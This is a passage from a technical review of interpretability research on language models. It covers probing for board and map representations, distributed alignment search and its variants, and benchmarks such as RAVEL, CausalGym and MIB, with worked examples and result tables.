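*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that the original linear result meant little. A baseline that knows who placed each disc but ignores all the flips gets 80% of squares right, more than the 74% that the linear black-or-white probe got in Garg's comparison. The mine-or-yours probe recovered 92% of the possible improvement over a similar baseline, so it must be reading the effect of the flips.

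Even the better variable doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that from around move 30, the network often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. Perhaps it uses shortcuts when few squares are empty. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edits, so the network may use the board alongside other methods.

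The main finding has held up in later work. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used a different method on several language models and recovered board positions with up to 99% accuracy. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on more than one version of the rules. A probe trained on the classic game worked about as well for editing boards in a variant as in the original, even though the probe directions for the two games were only moderately similar.

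### Maps, chess and unused information

Maps are another test of whether language models represent the world. Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes could read the coordinates of places from Llama-2, a language model from Meta. Garg checked how much of this the spelling of the names could explain. Short letter sequences accounted for 61% of the variation in coordinates for places around the world, but the probes still recovered 63% to 77% of what remained for the world and US maps. For New York City, spelling explained 33% and the probes 22% to 36%, so there is no good evidence of a city map. These comparisons test only what a probe can decode, not whether Llama-2 uses the coordinates.

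A model may not use the information that a probe decodes from it, even when the probe is nearly perfect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared two models trained on both text and images, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. In both, probes that read the whole activation vector were at least 99.9% accurate at the layers of interest. Editing a single direction worked in Chameleon-7B, but in BAGEL, editing one direction or several together did not give spatially selective control.

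The evidence from chess is mixed. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) found that linear probes could recover the board from a network trained on real games, and successfully used the probes to edit the network's representation of the board. But in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks and concluded that the decoded board had no causal role in most of them.

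One of their tests used an opponent that chose legal moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. If the network relied on that board, the opponent should have led it into illegal moves. Yet in all 12 networks trained on random games, this opponent caused illegal moves less often than one that played at random. When networks trained on the larger datasets made an illegal move against this opponent, the move was legal on the probe's board only 2% to 19% of the time. In the other cases, the probe's board correctly showed that the move was illegal, but the network played it anyway.

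Balogh and Jelasity also found that the directions that would improve the probe's board were almost perpendicular to those that would improve the next move. This is good evidence that the last step of the computation doesn't use the decoded board. But they probed only the last layer, and the network could have used the board earlier, as BERT may have done with phrase boundaries. They also didn't edit the board inside the network, so their results don't rule out a causal role in the middle layers, where the Othello edits began.

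## Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses directions by their effect on the network's behaviour, whereas the probing experiments chose a direction because it predicted a label and only afterwards checked whether editing along it changed behaviour. Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* because earlier interchange interventions copied the activations of whole neurons, but a network can spread one variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables.

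### One variable in two neurons

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network small enough to work through by hand. It computes AND, so the answer is True only if both inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network is

h₁ = cos 20° × x₁ − sin 20° × x₂ ≈ 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = sin 20° × x₁ + cos 20° × x₂ ≈ 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means True. The outputs are −1.80 for (0, 0), −1.20 for (0, 1), −0.52 for (1, 0) and 0.08 for (1, 1), so the network is correct on all four inputs.

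The high-level model has two variables, V₁ and V₂, one for each input, and outputs True if both are true. The obvious alignment map assigns V₁ to the first neuron and V₂ to the second. A test of V₁ can use (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source input. In the high-level model, copying V₁ from the source makes it true. V₂ is already true, so the output should become True.

The two neurons have values (−0.34, 0.94) on the base and (0.60, 1.28) on the source. Copying the first neuron's value from the source to the base gives (0.60, 0.94) and an output of about −0.26, which means False. The swap fails because the first input adds 0.94 to the first neuron and 0.34 to the second. Copying only the first neuron leaves out the 0.34, which the output needs to rise above zero.

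The solution is to rotate the pair of values back by 20° before copying anything. The hidden layer is just the input rotated by 20°, so this turns the base back into (0, 1) and the source into (1, 1). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28) and an output of about +0.08, which means True.

The neuron-by-neuron map passes 30 of the 32 possible swaps of a single variable, so its IIA is 94%. With the rotation, all 32 swaps pass. The high-level model was right, and the first test failed only because it matched variables to individual neurons.

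The same swap can be written without mentioning rotation. If r is a direction of length 1, and h_b and h_s are the activation vectors on the base and the source, the new vector is

h′ = h_b + (r · h_s − r · h_b) r

This removes the base's value along r, as in the erasure experiments, and substitutes the source's value. With r = (0.94, 0.34), the base's value is 0 and the source's is 1, so the swap adds r to the base, (−0.34, 0.94), and again gives (0.60, 1.28). *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses this one-dimensional form to study grammar.

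### The linear representation hypothesis

DAS looks for a subspace that carries the variable, so it can only work if there is one. This assumption is a form of the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022 as the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the hypothesis as

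h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where h is the activation vector and each c is the vector for one concept. The AND network satisfies this exactly, because its hidden layer is x₁ times (0.94, 0.34) plus x₂ times (−0.34, 0.94).

The idea predates its name. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman". But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows that such findings depend heavily on the test. For example, the GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies on one benchmark but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

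The survey distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which networks represent all features as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some features this way. The strong form has clear counterexamples. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Csordás and colleagues found that a recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form almost certainly false for transformers, but says directions approximate some human-interpretable features well enough to be useful.

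The weak form, by contrast, is nearly impossible to refute, because it claims only that some features are linear, and any feature that turns out not to be can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify the model, the location, the feature and the data, and whether the network uses the feature or it is merely readable. A DAS experiment specifies the first four and tests whether the network uses the feature.

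DAS can align a concept with a subspace of more than one dimension. For example, if a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle, swapping the activations' components in the circle's plane can copy the day from one input to another. A variable encoded as distance from a centre is harder to isolate, because any subspace that captures the distance also captures the direction from the centre.

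DAS also assumes that different variables occupy subspaces at right angles. Laird (2024), in *Distributed Alignment Search*, justifies this by saying that the causal variables are independent, but a network need not store independent variables at right angles. If the AND network had stored its two inputs at some other angle, no rotation would have separated them exactly. The swap also reads and writes a concept along the same direction, but the direction that reads a concept off an activation need not be the one that changes it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* cites work by Park and colleagues on how these directions relate.

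### How the search works

In the AND network, the right rotation was known in advance. In a trained network, DAS has to learn it:

1. Choose a site in the network and a number of dimensions, k, for the high-level variable.
2. Start with an arbitrary orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing lengths or angles.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both activation vectors at the site by R.
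4. Copy the chosen k coordinates from the source to the base, undo the rotation, and let the network finish its run on the base.
5. Compare the network's output with the high-level model's answer after the matching swap.
6. Adjust R by gradient descent to bring the two closer, leaving the network's own weights frozen, and repeat with new pairs.
7. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

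Steps 3 and 4 make up a distributed interchange intervention. As a formula, in the notation of Lee and colleagues, it is

h′ = Rᵀ[ (I − Π) R h_b + Π R h_s ]

Π keeps the k chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, I − Π does the reverse, and Rᵀ undoes the rotation. If the high-level model has two variables, each gets its own block of coordinates, and a swap can replace either block alone or both blocks, each from a different source.

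IIA can't guide the gradient descent directly, because it only counts right and wrong answers and so doesn't respond to tiny changes in R. DAS instead minimises the cross-entropy

loss(R) = − Σ log p_R( H(b, s) )

where H(b, s) is the high-level model's answer and p_R is the probability that the network gives it after the swap. For example, if the network gives the predicted answer a probability of 0.5, that pair adds 0.69 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds only 0.11.

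A probe can succeed with a direction that the network ignores, but copying values along only that direction would not reduce the DAS loss. However, DAS optimises the same behaviour that later serves as evidence, so a high score may be partly due to the search.

The researcher still chooses the site and the number of dimensions. A later version, used in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for example, learns the number of dimensions too. Choosing the site can take a lot of computation, and *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes DAS as assuming that researchers can search over locations by brute force. Geiger and colleagues note that any invertible, differentiable function could in principle replace the rotation, and *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trains nonlinear maps in a similar way.

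### The same-or-different network

For their first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on the same-or-different task, using a random vector for each object. The network got every answer right, even on objects it had never seen. They then ran DAS with each of the three causal models from the first section, using 640,000 examples of swaps per model. The two answers were equally common, so guessing would score 50%.

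These are the scores for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight dimensions per variable:

| High-level model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Left equality | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| First input | 52% | 53% | 51% |

The first layer therefore behaves as if it holds *L* and *R* in separate subspaces. The first-input model does no better than chance. Scores drop in the later layers, presumably because the network has started to combine the two comparisons into an answer. The scores are the best of three runs, measured on the pairs used for training.

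Eight dimensions for each of two variables use the entire 16-neuron layer, but the result doesn't depend on using all of it. With two dimensions per variable, IIA was still 97%, and with one it was 88%. In a network with 32 neurons per layer, the first-layer score for both equalities ranged from 93% to 99%.

The rotation made a large difference. Geiger and colleagues also tried assigning each variable to a block of neighbouring neurons, and the best assignment scored 60% for both equalities in the first layer. Converting the learned rotation into the closest assignment of variables to individual neurons gave 73%. Without DAS, a researcher would probably have concluded that the network doesn't compute the two equalities.

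A longer search through neurons would not have been practical either. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, so testing them all at roughly one second each would take 19 years, whereas DAS took 502 seconds. An exhaustive search would also have been limited to whole neurons.

The 90% score for the left-equality model is odd, because a network that fits the both-equalities model also fits this one. A rotation that scored about 100% therefore existed, but DAS missed it in all three runs, so a low DAS score can mean that the search failed.

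High scores can also be misleading. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, whose accuracy on the task was 50%. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because such a layer contains so many random mechanisms that some can be used to raise the score. The 100% score in a 16-neuron layer is therefore more convincing than the same score would be in a very wide one.

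### The word-entailment network

The second experiment reused the negation task from the 2020 study of BERT, in which "dancing" entails "moving" but "not moving" entails "not dancing". Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on 10,000 examples until it answered every example correctly, including held-out ones. The high-level model follows the same rule as before but now has two true-or-false variables, one for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the first sentence's word entails the second's.

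They searched only the vector at the special token that BERT uses for classification. A rotation of that vector has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000. Rotating the vectors at all token positions together would have required about 15.4 billion. Researchers can reduce the number of entries by learning only the directions they intend to swap. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) does this with a matrix that has k columns, one for each direction.

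With 256 dimensions per variable, the scores were:

| High-level model | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and word entailment | 67% | 100% | 86% |
| Word entailment only | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Identity of one word | 88% | 96% | 88% |

These are again the best of three runs on the training pairs. The nearest maps to individual neurons scored between 47% and 51%, so the rotation was necessary here too. The 2020 study, which copied whole vectors in a differently trained BERT, had found only small groups of examples on which every swap worked.

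The perfect score in layer 9 may not mean that BERT has a variable for entailment between words. A model that only stores one of the words and compares the two later scored almost as well (third row).

### What a variable is made of

Geiger and colleagues therefore examined the subspaces that DAS had found. They froze the first rotation and trained a second one within the variable's subspace, using half of its dimensions. They trained the second rotation to isolate a part that behaved like the identity of a single input, which was one of the words for BERT and the first object for the same-or-different network.

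Suppose the base contains "car" and "vehicle". The first word entails the second because every car is a vehicle. If part of the subspace stores the second word, copying "taxi" into it should make the pair "car" and "taxi". Not every car is a taxi, so the answer should change. If the subspace held only the value "true", it would have no separate word to replace.

For BERT, the second search scored 97% to 98%. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the supposed entailment variable was a data structure holding two words. The entailment model still fits, because the two words determine whether one entails the other. But it is a coarse description of what layer 9 stores, and the comparison seems to happen later in the network.

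This check depends on the choice of pairs. If the base contains "dog" and "poodle" and the source contains "cat" and "animal", copying the word "animal" makes the answer "entails", but so does copying the source's truth value, since a cat is an animal. If the base contains "poodle" and "puppy" and the source contains "animal" and "dog", copying the word "dog" gives entailment, but copying the source's truth value does not. The 97% is good evidence for stored words only if the test included enough pairs like the second, where the two predictions differ.

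For the same-or-different network, the same check scored 50% to 51% at every size tried. DAS could not find the first object inside the subspace for *L*, which suggests that the subspace holds the result of the comparison but not the objects compared. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, as the left-equality score showed. However, the first-input model also stayed at chance when DAS searched the whole first layer.

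Geiger and colleagues take this to mean that the network truly implements the symbolic algorithm and differs from it only in implementation. So the two experiments both reached 100% IIA but support different conclusions about which concepts the networks had formed. Someone looking for a human concept in a network needs to check both that a subspace behaves like the concept and that it doesn't just store the information from which the concept can be computed.

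### Building the structure in

DAS trains the rotation and keeps the network's weights fixed. Interchange intervention training, an earlier method, uses the same kind of loss to train the weights instead. The researcher decides in advance which neurons should represent each variable, then trains the network until swapping those neurons' values has the effects that the high-level model predicts.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it on another small AND network. At first, this network gets all four inputs right but fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps, for an IIA of 81.25%. After one training update on a failed swap, it passes all 32, and its ordinary answers are unchanged.

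They also tested whether the added structure helps a network generalise. One task shows four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. During training, certain digits never appeared in certain positions. A network with standard training scored 99.1% on the training examples and 0% on the test examples. With interchange intervention training, the test score rose to 93.9%.

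Much of this gain came from extra swaps of activations between different positions, for example from the top right to the bottom left. The researchers included these swaps on the grounds that every position holds the same kind of thing. Without them, test accuracy was 0.09%. Training on new examples made by cutting and pasting digit images between existing ones achieved 90.9%, so most of the improvement did not require intervening inside the network.

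On a navigation task, the method helped with new combinations of colour, size and shape but much less with longer routes, where accuracy rose from 5.7% to 10.2%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) later used the method to forecast blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes.

The method requires someone to know a good causal model beforehand. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) makes this point when contrasting the method with an approach in which the network has to infer its own functional organisation. Success is also weak evidence of what ordinary training produces, because the researcher put the structure there.

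Experiments with interchange intervention training show that a large network, like a toy one, can be accurate without having the internal structure of the causal model. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on the sentence pairs with "every", "some" and "no" from the 2021 study. Adding more training examples produced a model with perfect accuracy but a very low IIA for the relation between the sentences' verb phrases. When they used interchange intervention training and placed the variable for this relation in the sixth layer or later, both scores were close to 100%.

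## Scaling the tests to models with billions of parameters

DAS reached its perfect scores in networks trained for a single task. The same-or-different network has three hidden layers of 16 neurons, which gives only 48 combinations of layer and subspace size to try. A language model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers has 2,560 vectors to intervene on when it reads an 80-token prompt. Each vector has 4,096 possible subspace sizes, so trying every combination would take more than 10 million searches for one variable. Each search is also larger, because a full rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries instead of 256.

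There may also be more causal models to consider, since a general-purpose model could solve a task in ways nobody expected. Researchers have found faster ways to search for sites and subspaces, but a person still has to think of the causal models.

### Learning the size of a subspace

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. Gradient descent works by small adjustments and can't adjust a whole number such as "eight dimensions" slightly. Boundless DAS therefore uses boundaries that can lie anywhere between 0 and the length of the vector. After the rotation, variable j gets the coordinates between boundaries b(j) and b(j + 1). Its mask at coordinate k is

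M(k) = sigmoid( (k − b(j)) / β ) × sigmoid( (b(j + 1) − k) / β )

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with large negative numbers close to 0 and large positive ones close to 1. The mask is therefore high between the boundaries and low outside them. With one variable, the swap during training is a blend:

new value = (1 − M(k)) × base value + M(k) × source value

A lower temperature, β, makes the boundaries sharper. Suppose the boundaries are at 4 and 8. With β = 2, the mask is 0.53 at coordinate 6 and 0.26 at coordinate 10, so the swap copies about half of the first coordinate and a quarter of the second. With β = 0.1, the masks are almost exactly 1 and 0. Training starts at a high temperature so that gradient descent can use the effect of small boundary changes to improve the boundaries. Lowering the temperature during training gradually turns the blend into an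 ordinary swap. For the final test, Wu and colleagues round every mask to 0 or 1.

In successful runs, a variable needed only 5% to 10% of the vector, or roughly 200 to 400 of 4,096 dimensions. In unsuccessful runs, the subspace shrank to nothing. Boundless DAS doesn't choose the layer or token position, so Wu and colleagues still had to search layers and positions one by one.

### Alpaca and the price range

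Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They knew of no earlier work that had applied causal abstraction to a large general-purpose language model. The study is a good example of how to test several hypotheses against each other, although Alpaca is small and old by today's standards.

The prompt asked Alpaca to say yes if an amount was within a price range and no otherwise. For a range of $1.30 to $8.55, for example, the answer is yes for $3.50 and no for $9.50. Wu and colleagues used only ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide because Alpaca made too many mistakes on others. Even so, its accuracy was 85%.

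They compared four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

| Causal model | What the tested variables hold | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | About 50% |
| Left and right boundary | The same, plus whether it is below the upper limit | 86% | About 50% |
| Midpoint distance | The middle of the range | 70% | About 60% |
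| Bracket identity | Both limits, as one interval | 72% | About 60% |

A single swap can distinguish the left-and-right model from the bracket model. Suppose the base input is $8 with a range of $2 to $6, and the source input is $4 with a range of $1 to $5. The correct answer for the base is no because $8 is above the upper limit. In the left-and-right model, copying "below the upper limit" from the source makes both conditions true, so the answer changes to yes. In the bracket model, copying the source's interval leaves the answer at no because $8 isn't between $1 and $5.

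The two boundary models scored at least as high as Alpaca's accuracy on the task and about 36 to 40 points above their baselines. The other two models were only 10 to 12 points above theirs. This is good evidence that Alpaca compares the amount with each limit separately. The fit of both boundary models is unsurprising, because the left-boundary model is a less detailed version of the other.

The low score for bracket identity is harder to interpret. Alpaca has to process the limits before it can compare the amount with them, so it presumably represents them somewhere. But Wu and colleagues searched only seven of the 32 layers, and only from the first digit of the amount onwards, with the token just before it as a control. Alpaca could store the interval earlier in the prompt, where the limits appear.

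Alpaca seemed to finish the comparisons around layer 10, a token or two after the amount. Scores then dropped for several tokens and rose again at the last token, which suggests that Alpaca copies the results there before answering.

Next, Wu and colleagues kept the learned rotation fixed and changed the prompt:

- They trained a rotation on the range $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 94% on the first range and 95% on the second.
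- They put irrelevant text before the instruction, using 20 passages written by GPT-4. IIA was 83%.
- They asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. IIA was again 83%, although scores fell in the top layers at the last token, where Alpaca is presumably choosing the word to output.

These tests matter because Boundless DAS, like ordinary DAS, can raise IIA even in an untrained network. On a LLaMA with random weights, it reached up to 69% IIA, close to the 66% that always giving the most common answer would score. But the rotation it learned scored 0% on every changed prompt and on a second random network.

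Another test used only inputs that Alpaca got wrong. Wu and colleagues contrast the resulting IIA of 71% with a task accuracy of zero, and suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism but narrowly misses the right answer. However, zero is too low a baseline. Because Alpaca's original answers are all wrong, a swap that does nothing will pass whenever the swap should reverse the correct answer. That is probably the case about half the time, so the 71% is only modest support for that suggestion.

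### Searching fewer places

HyperDAS, from Sun and colleagues, uses a transformer to pick the token positions where a concept is represented and learn the features of the residual stream there, so the researcher doesn't have to try every position. The transformer is a hypernetwork, meaning that its output configures another procedure.

*PLOT* (2026) takes a different approach. It first measures what a swap at each site does to the output, then looks for the sites whose effects resemble those of a high-level variable. It works as follows:

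1. Choose a set of candidate sites, which can be single neurons, groups of directions or whole layers.
2. Take many pairs of base and source inputs. For each high-level variable, record how every swap changes the causal model's output. This record is the variable's effect signature.
3. Swap each candidate site in the network on the same pairs, and record the changes in its output probabilities in the same way.
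4. Match the two collections of signatures using optimal transport.
5. On a second set of pairs, decide how many of the best-matching sites to use for each variable and how strongly to change them.
6. Measure IIA on a third set.

Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move a quantity from one set of points to another. If u(i) is the signature of variable i and v(j) that of site j, the method chooses weights Π(i, j) that minimise

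Σ Π(i, j) × ‖u(i) − v(j)‖²

Each variable sends out an equal share of the total weight, and each site receives an equal share. An additional term spreads the weights out and makes the calculation fast. For example, suppose three swaps of *R* should change the probability of "True" by −1, 0 and +1. A site that changes it by −0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 has a squared distance of 0.06 from those targets, compared with 2 for a site with no effect. The first site will tend to get much more of *R*'s weight.

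Requiring every site to receive the same amount is a problem in a large model, where most sites may be irrelevant. *PLOT* relaxes this requirement for such models, so irrelevant sites can receive almost nothing.

The search can also run in stages, first matching whole layers and then looking for smaller sites within the best layer. At each chosen site, the intervention adds the difference between the source and base values, scaled by the site's weight and an overall strength. This change can be smaller or larger than a full swap, so it may set a site to a value the network never produces there. Alternatively, PLOT can choose only the layer, and DAS can then be used to learn the subspace.

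*PLOT* compares these options on three tasks. The first is the same-or-different task. In the second, a small recurrent network adds two four-digit binary numbers, and the variables are the carried digits. In the third, Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers, answers multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. The two-stage searches in the table use principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

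| Task | Method | IIA | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | PLOT, one stage | 99.3% | 4 seconds |
| Same or different | Full DAS search | 99.7% | 184 seconds |
| Binary addition | PLOT, two stages | 93.6% | 20 seconds |
| Binary addition | PLOT, then DAS | 99.1% | 15 seconds |
| Binary addition | Full DAS search | 99.1% | 55 seconds |
| Multiple choice | PLOT, two stages | 86.1% | 68 minutes |
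| Multiple choice | Learned mask | 85.7% | 15 minutes |
| Multiple choice | PLOT, then DAS | 87.5% | 25 minutes |
| Multiple choice | Full DAS search | 89.6% | 510 minutes |

PLOT followed by DAS was therefore about 3.6 times as fast as a full search on addition and 20 times as fast on multiple choice. In the language model, the faster method was slightly less accurate, mostly because IIA on the variable for the position of the correct answer fell from 92% to 88%.

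PLOT on its own looks less useful for large models. The learned mask, which uses gradient descent to select which principal components to swap, was about as accurate and more than four times as fast. The task was also easier for all the methods than in the Alpaca study, because they searched only the last token position.

The result for the same-or-different task is surprising because PLOT used single neurons without any rotation, while blocks of neurons had scored only 60% in Geiger and colleagues' version of the network. The results don't contradict each other, since the two networks were trained differently and PLOT can combine neurons from several layers and adjust how strongly it changes them. But they suggest that a poor score for one neuron-based search doesn't prove that a rotation is necessary.

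### Isolating one attribute of a city

A faster search is useful only if it finds the right subspace. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) compares methods on whether they can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For its 3,552 cities, the attributes are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

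Suppose the base prompt mentions Paris and the source mentions Tokyo. If a subspace represents the continent, swapping it should make the model say that Paris is in Asia. The same swap should not change the language that people in Paris speak. Huang and colleagues call the success rate on the first kind of test Cause and on the second Iso, for isolation. The final score is their average:

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

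They tested Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model, using the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. The table shows the best result across layers, first on entities held out of training and then on held-out prompt wordings.

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task mask over neurons | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Mask over neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
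| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Whole-state patching | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and describes each activation vector using only a few of them. Its training doesn't use the causal model, so Huang and colleagues had to train a classifier afterwards to choose the features for each attribute. Unlike ordinary DAS, multi-task DAS also penalises changes to the other attributes during training.

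These scores are less impressive than they look, because an intervention that did nothing would get about 50% on Disentangle. It would get almost 0% on Cause and almost 100% on Iso, since the benchmark mostly uses prompts that the model answers correctly. Several methods scored below this baseline, and the best was only 10 to 16 points above it.

Some attributes were much harder to separate than others. Multi-task DAS could separate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. The same pairs were difficult for all five methods that learn from labelled attributes or from swaps, which suggests that the difficulty comes from how Llama2 represents the attributes. Attributes also became easier to separate in later layers. For country, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so a failed test in an early layer is weak evidence about the model as a whole.

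### Grammar in models of different sizes

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared methods on 29 tasks, almost all about English grammar, in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one task, the base input is "The author near the senators" and the source input is "The authors near the senators". Replacing the base's value along the right direction with the source's value should make the model continue with "are" instead of "is".

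Each method had to find a single direction from 400 training examples. The score compares the odds of the two words before and after the swap:

score = log( [p(is) / p(are)] before × [p(are) / p(is)] after )

If "is" was nine times as likely as "are" before the swap and "are" is nine times as likely as "is" afterwards, the score is log 81, or about 4.4. A swap with no effect scores 0. Unlike IIA, this score keeps rising as the model becomes more confident in the new answer.

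Arora and colleagues scored each method by its effect at the best token position in each layer, averaged over all layers. DAS had the largest effect at every model size, followed by linear probes and then by the difference between the average activations for the two classes. In the largest model, DAS scored 9.95, linear probes 3.42 and the difference in averages 2.91, compared with 0.01 for a random direction.

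DAS is the only one of these methods that trains on the model's output, which could account for part of its lead. To check, Arora and colleagues replaced the correct words with "dog" and "give" and subtracted each method's score on this arbitrary task from its score on the real one. After this correction, probes scored higher than DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters, with 3.79 against 2.48 in the largest. The ranking therefore depends on whether the goal is the strongest control over behaviour or the least ability to produce arbitrary behaviour.

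CausalGym also tracked how the one-billion-parameter Pythia learned two grammatical rules during training. One allows "any" after "no athlete" but not after "the athlete" in sentences like "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed any". At first, the model moved information from the first word directly to the end of the sentence. Later, at distinct points in training, it began passing the information through words in between, first "has" and then also "that". Testing only the finished model would miss these changes.

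### A causal variable that nobody has found

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark, with models from GPT-2 Small, at 117 million parameters, to Llama-3.1 8B. One of its two tracks tests methods for finding causal variables. This track uses multiple-choice questions about colours, school science questions, two-digit addition, the city attributes from RAVEL, and sentences in which the model must choose between two names. The score is IIA for every task except the one with names, where it is the error in predicting how strongly the model prefers one name.

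For multiple-choice questions, the causal model first finds the position of the correct answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the correct answer is the second of four choices labeled A, B, C and D in the base input, and the fourth of four labeled P, Q, R and S in the source input. Copying the position from the source to the base should give D, and copying the letter should give S. A method that confuses the two variables can't produce both results.

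These are results for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Answer's letter | Answer's position | Carried digit | City's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94% (100%) | 77% (91%) | 54% (65%) | 58% (64%) |
| Mask over neurons | 86% (100%) | 66% (73%) | 47% (58%) | 53% (59%) |
| Mask over sparse autoencoder features | 80% (99%) | 58% (65%) | 38% (55%) | 50% (57%) |
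| Mask over principal components | 65% (99%) | 53% (74%) | 37% (56%) | 48% (54%) |
| Whole-state patching | 77% (100%) | 46% (68%) | 35% (45%) | 47% (53%) |

DAS was the best method overall, though not in every case. Mueller and colleagues expected this because only DAS used the causal model to learn the features themselves. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons. The perfect scores for the answer's letter are weak evidence for any of the methods, since whole-state patching achieved them too, and copying the whole vector in a late layer may just copy the output.

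The most interesting failure was in locating the carried digit. In 17 + 25, the 7 and the 5 add up to more than 9, so you carry a 1 and get 42. In 30 + 47, the carried digit is 0. Copying the carried digit from the second sum to the first should therefore change the answer from 42 to 32. Llama-3.1 gets 96% of addition problems right, yet no method found a subspace where copying reliably had this effect. Gemma-2's results were no better than chance.

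These models may have no such variable, or they may represent it in a way that directions can't capture. Llama-3.1 reads a two-digit number as one token, so it doesn't particularly need to add digit by digit as people do. A model can evidently be very good at a task even when the most familiar human method poorly describes how it does the task.

### Nonlinear methods

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition connected with an interpretability workshop, used MIB to compare new methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that only one team entered the causal variable track, submitting two nonlinear extensions of DAS. One adds a small neural network during training, while the other only passes the features through tanh, which maps each number to a value between −1 and 1.

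The largest gains were on RAVEL. In Llama-3.1's best layer, the simpler extension raised IIA from 64% to 79% for a city's country, from 70% to 79% for its language and from 83% to 89% for its continent. The extension with the neural network did about as well. Gains on multiple choice were smaller. For example, IIA for the answer's position in Llama-3.1 rose from 77% to 81% on average.

Neither extension has made progress on the carried digit. The simpler one scored 53% on average and 65% in the best layer, about the same as DAS, and the team didn't submit a result for the other. The simpler one's score is weak evidence against the idea that the model encodes the digit but linear methods can't find it, although many other nonlinear methods are possible.

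It's also unclear why the extensions helped. The small neural network is used only in training, so it may have helped the search find a better subspace even if the variable itself is linear. Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear methods may be flexible enough to find features the model doesn't have, and call for more controls.

### Transfer between languages

A direction that works on new inputs is more convincing than one that works only on inputs like those it was trained on. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tests whether directions transfer between languages, using 15 languages and four models with 1 billion to 3.4 billion parameters. For instance, it uses DAS to find the direction that controls whether a model follows "the man near the cabinet" with "is" or "are", then swaps the activation's component along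 that direction in Italian and checks whether "è" changes to "sono".

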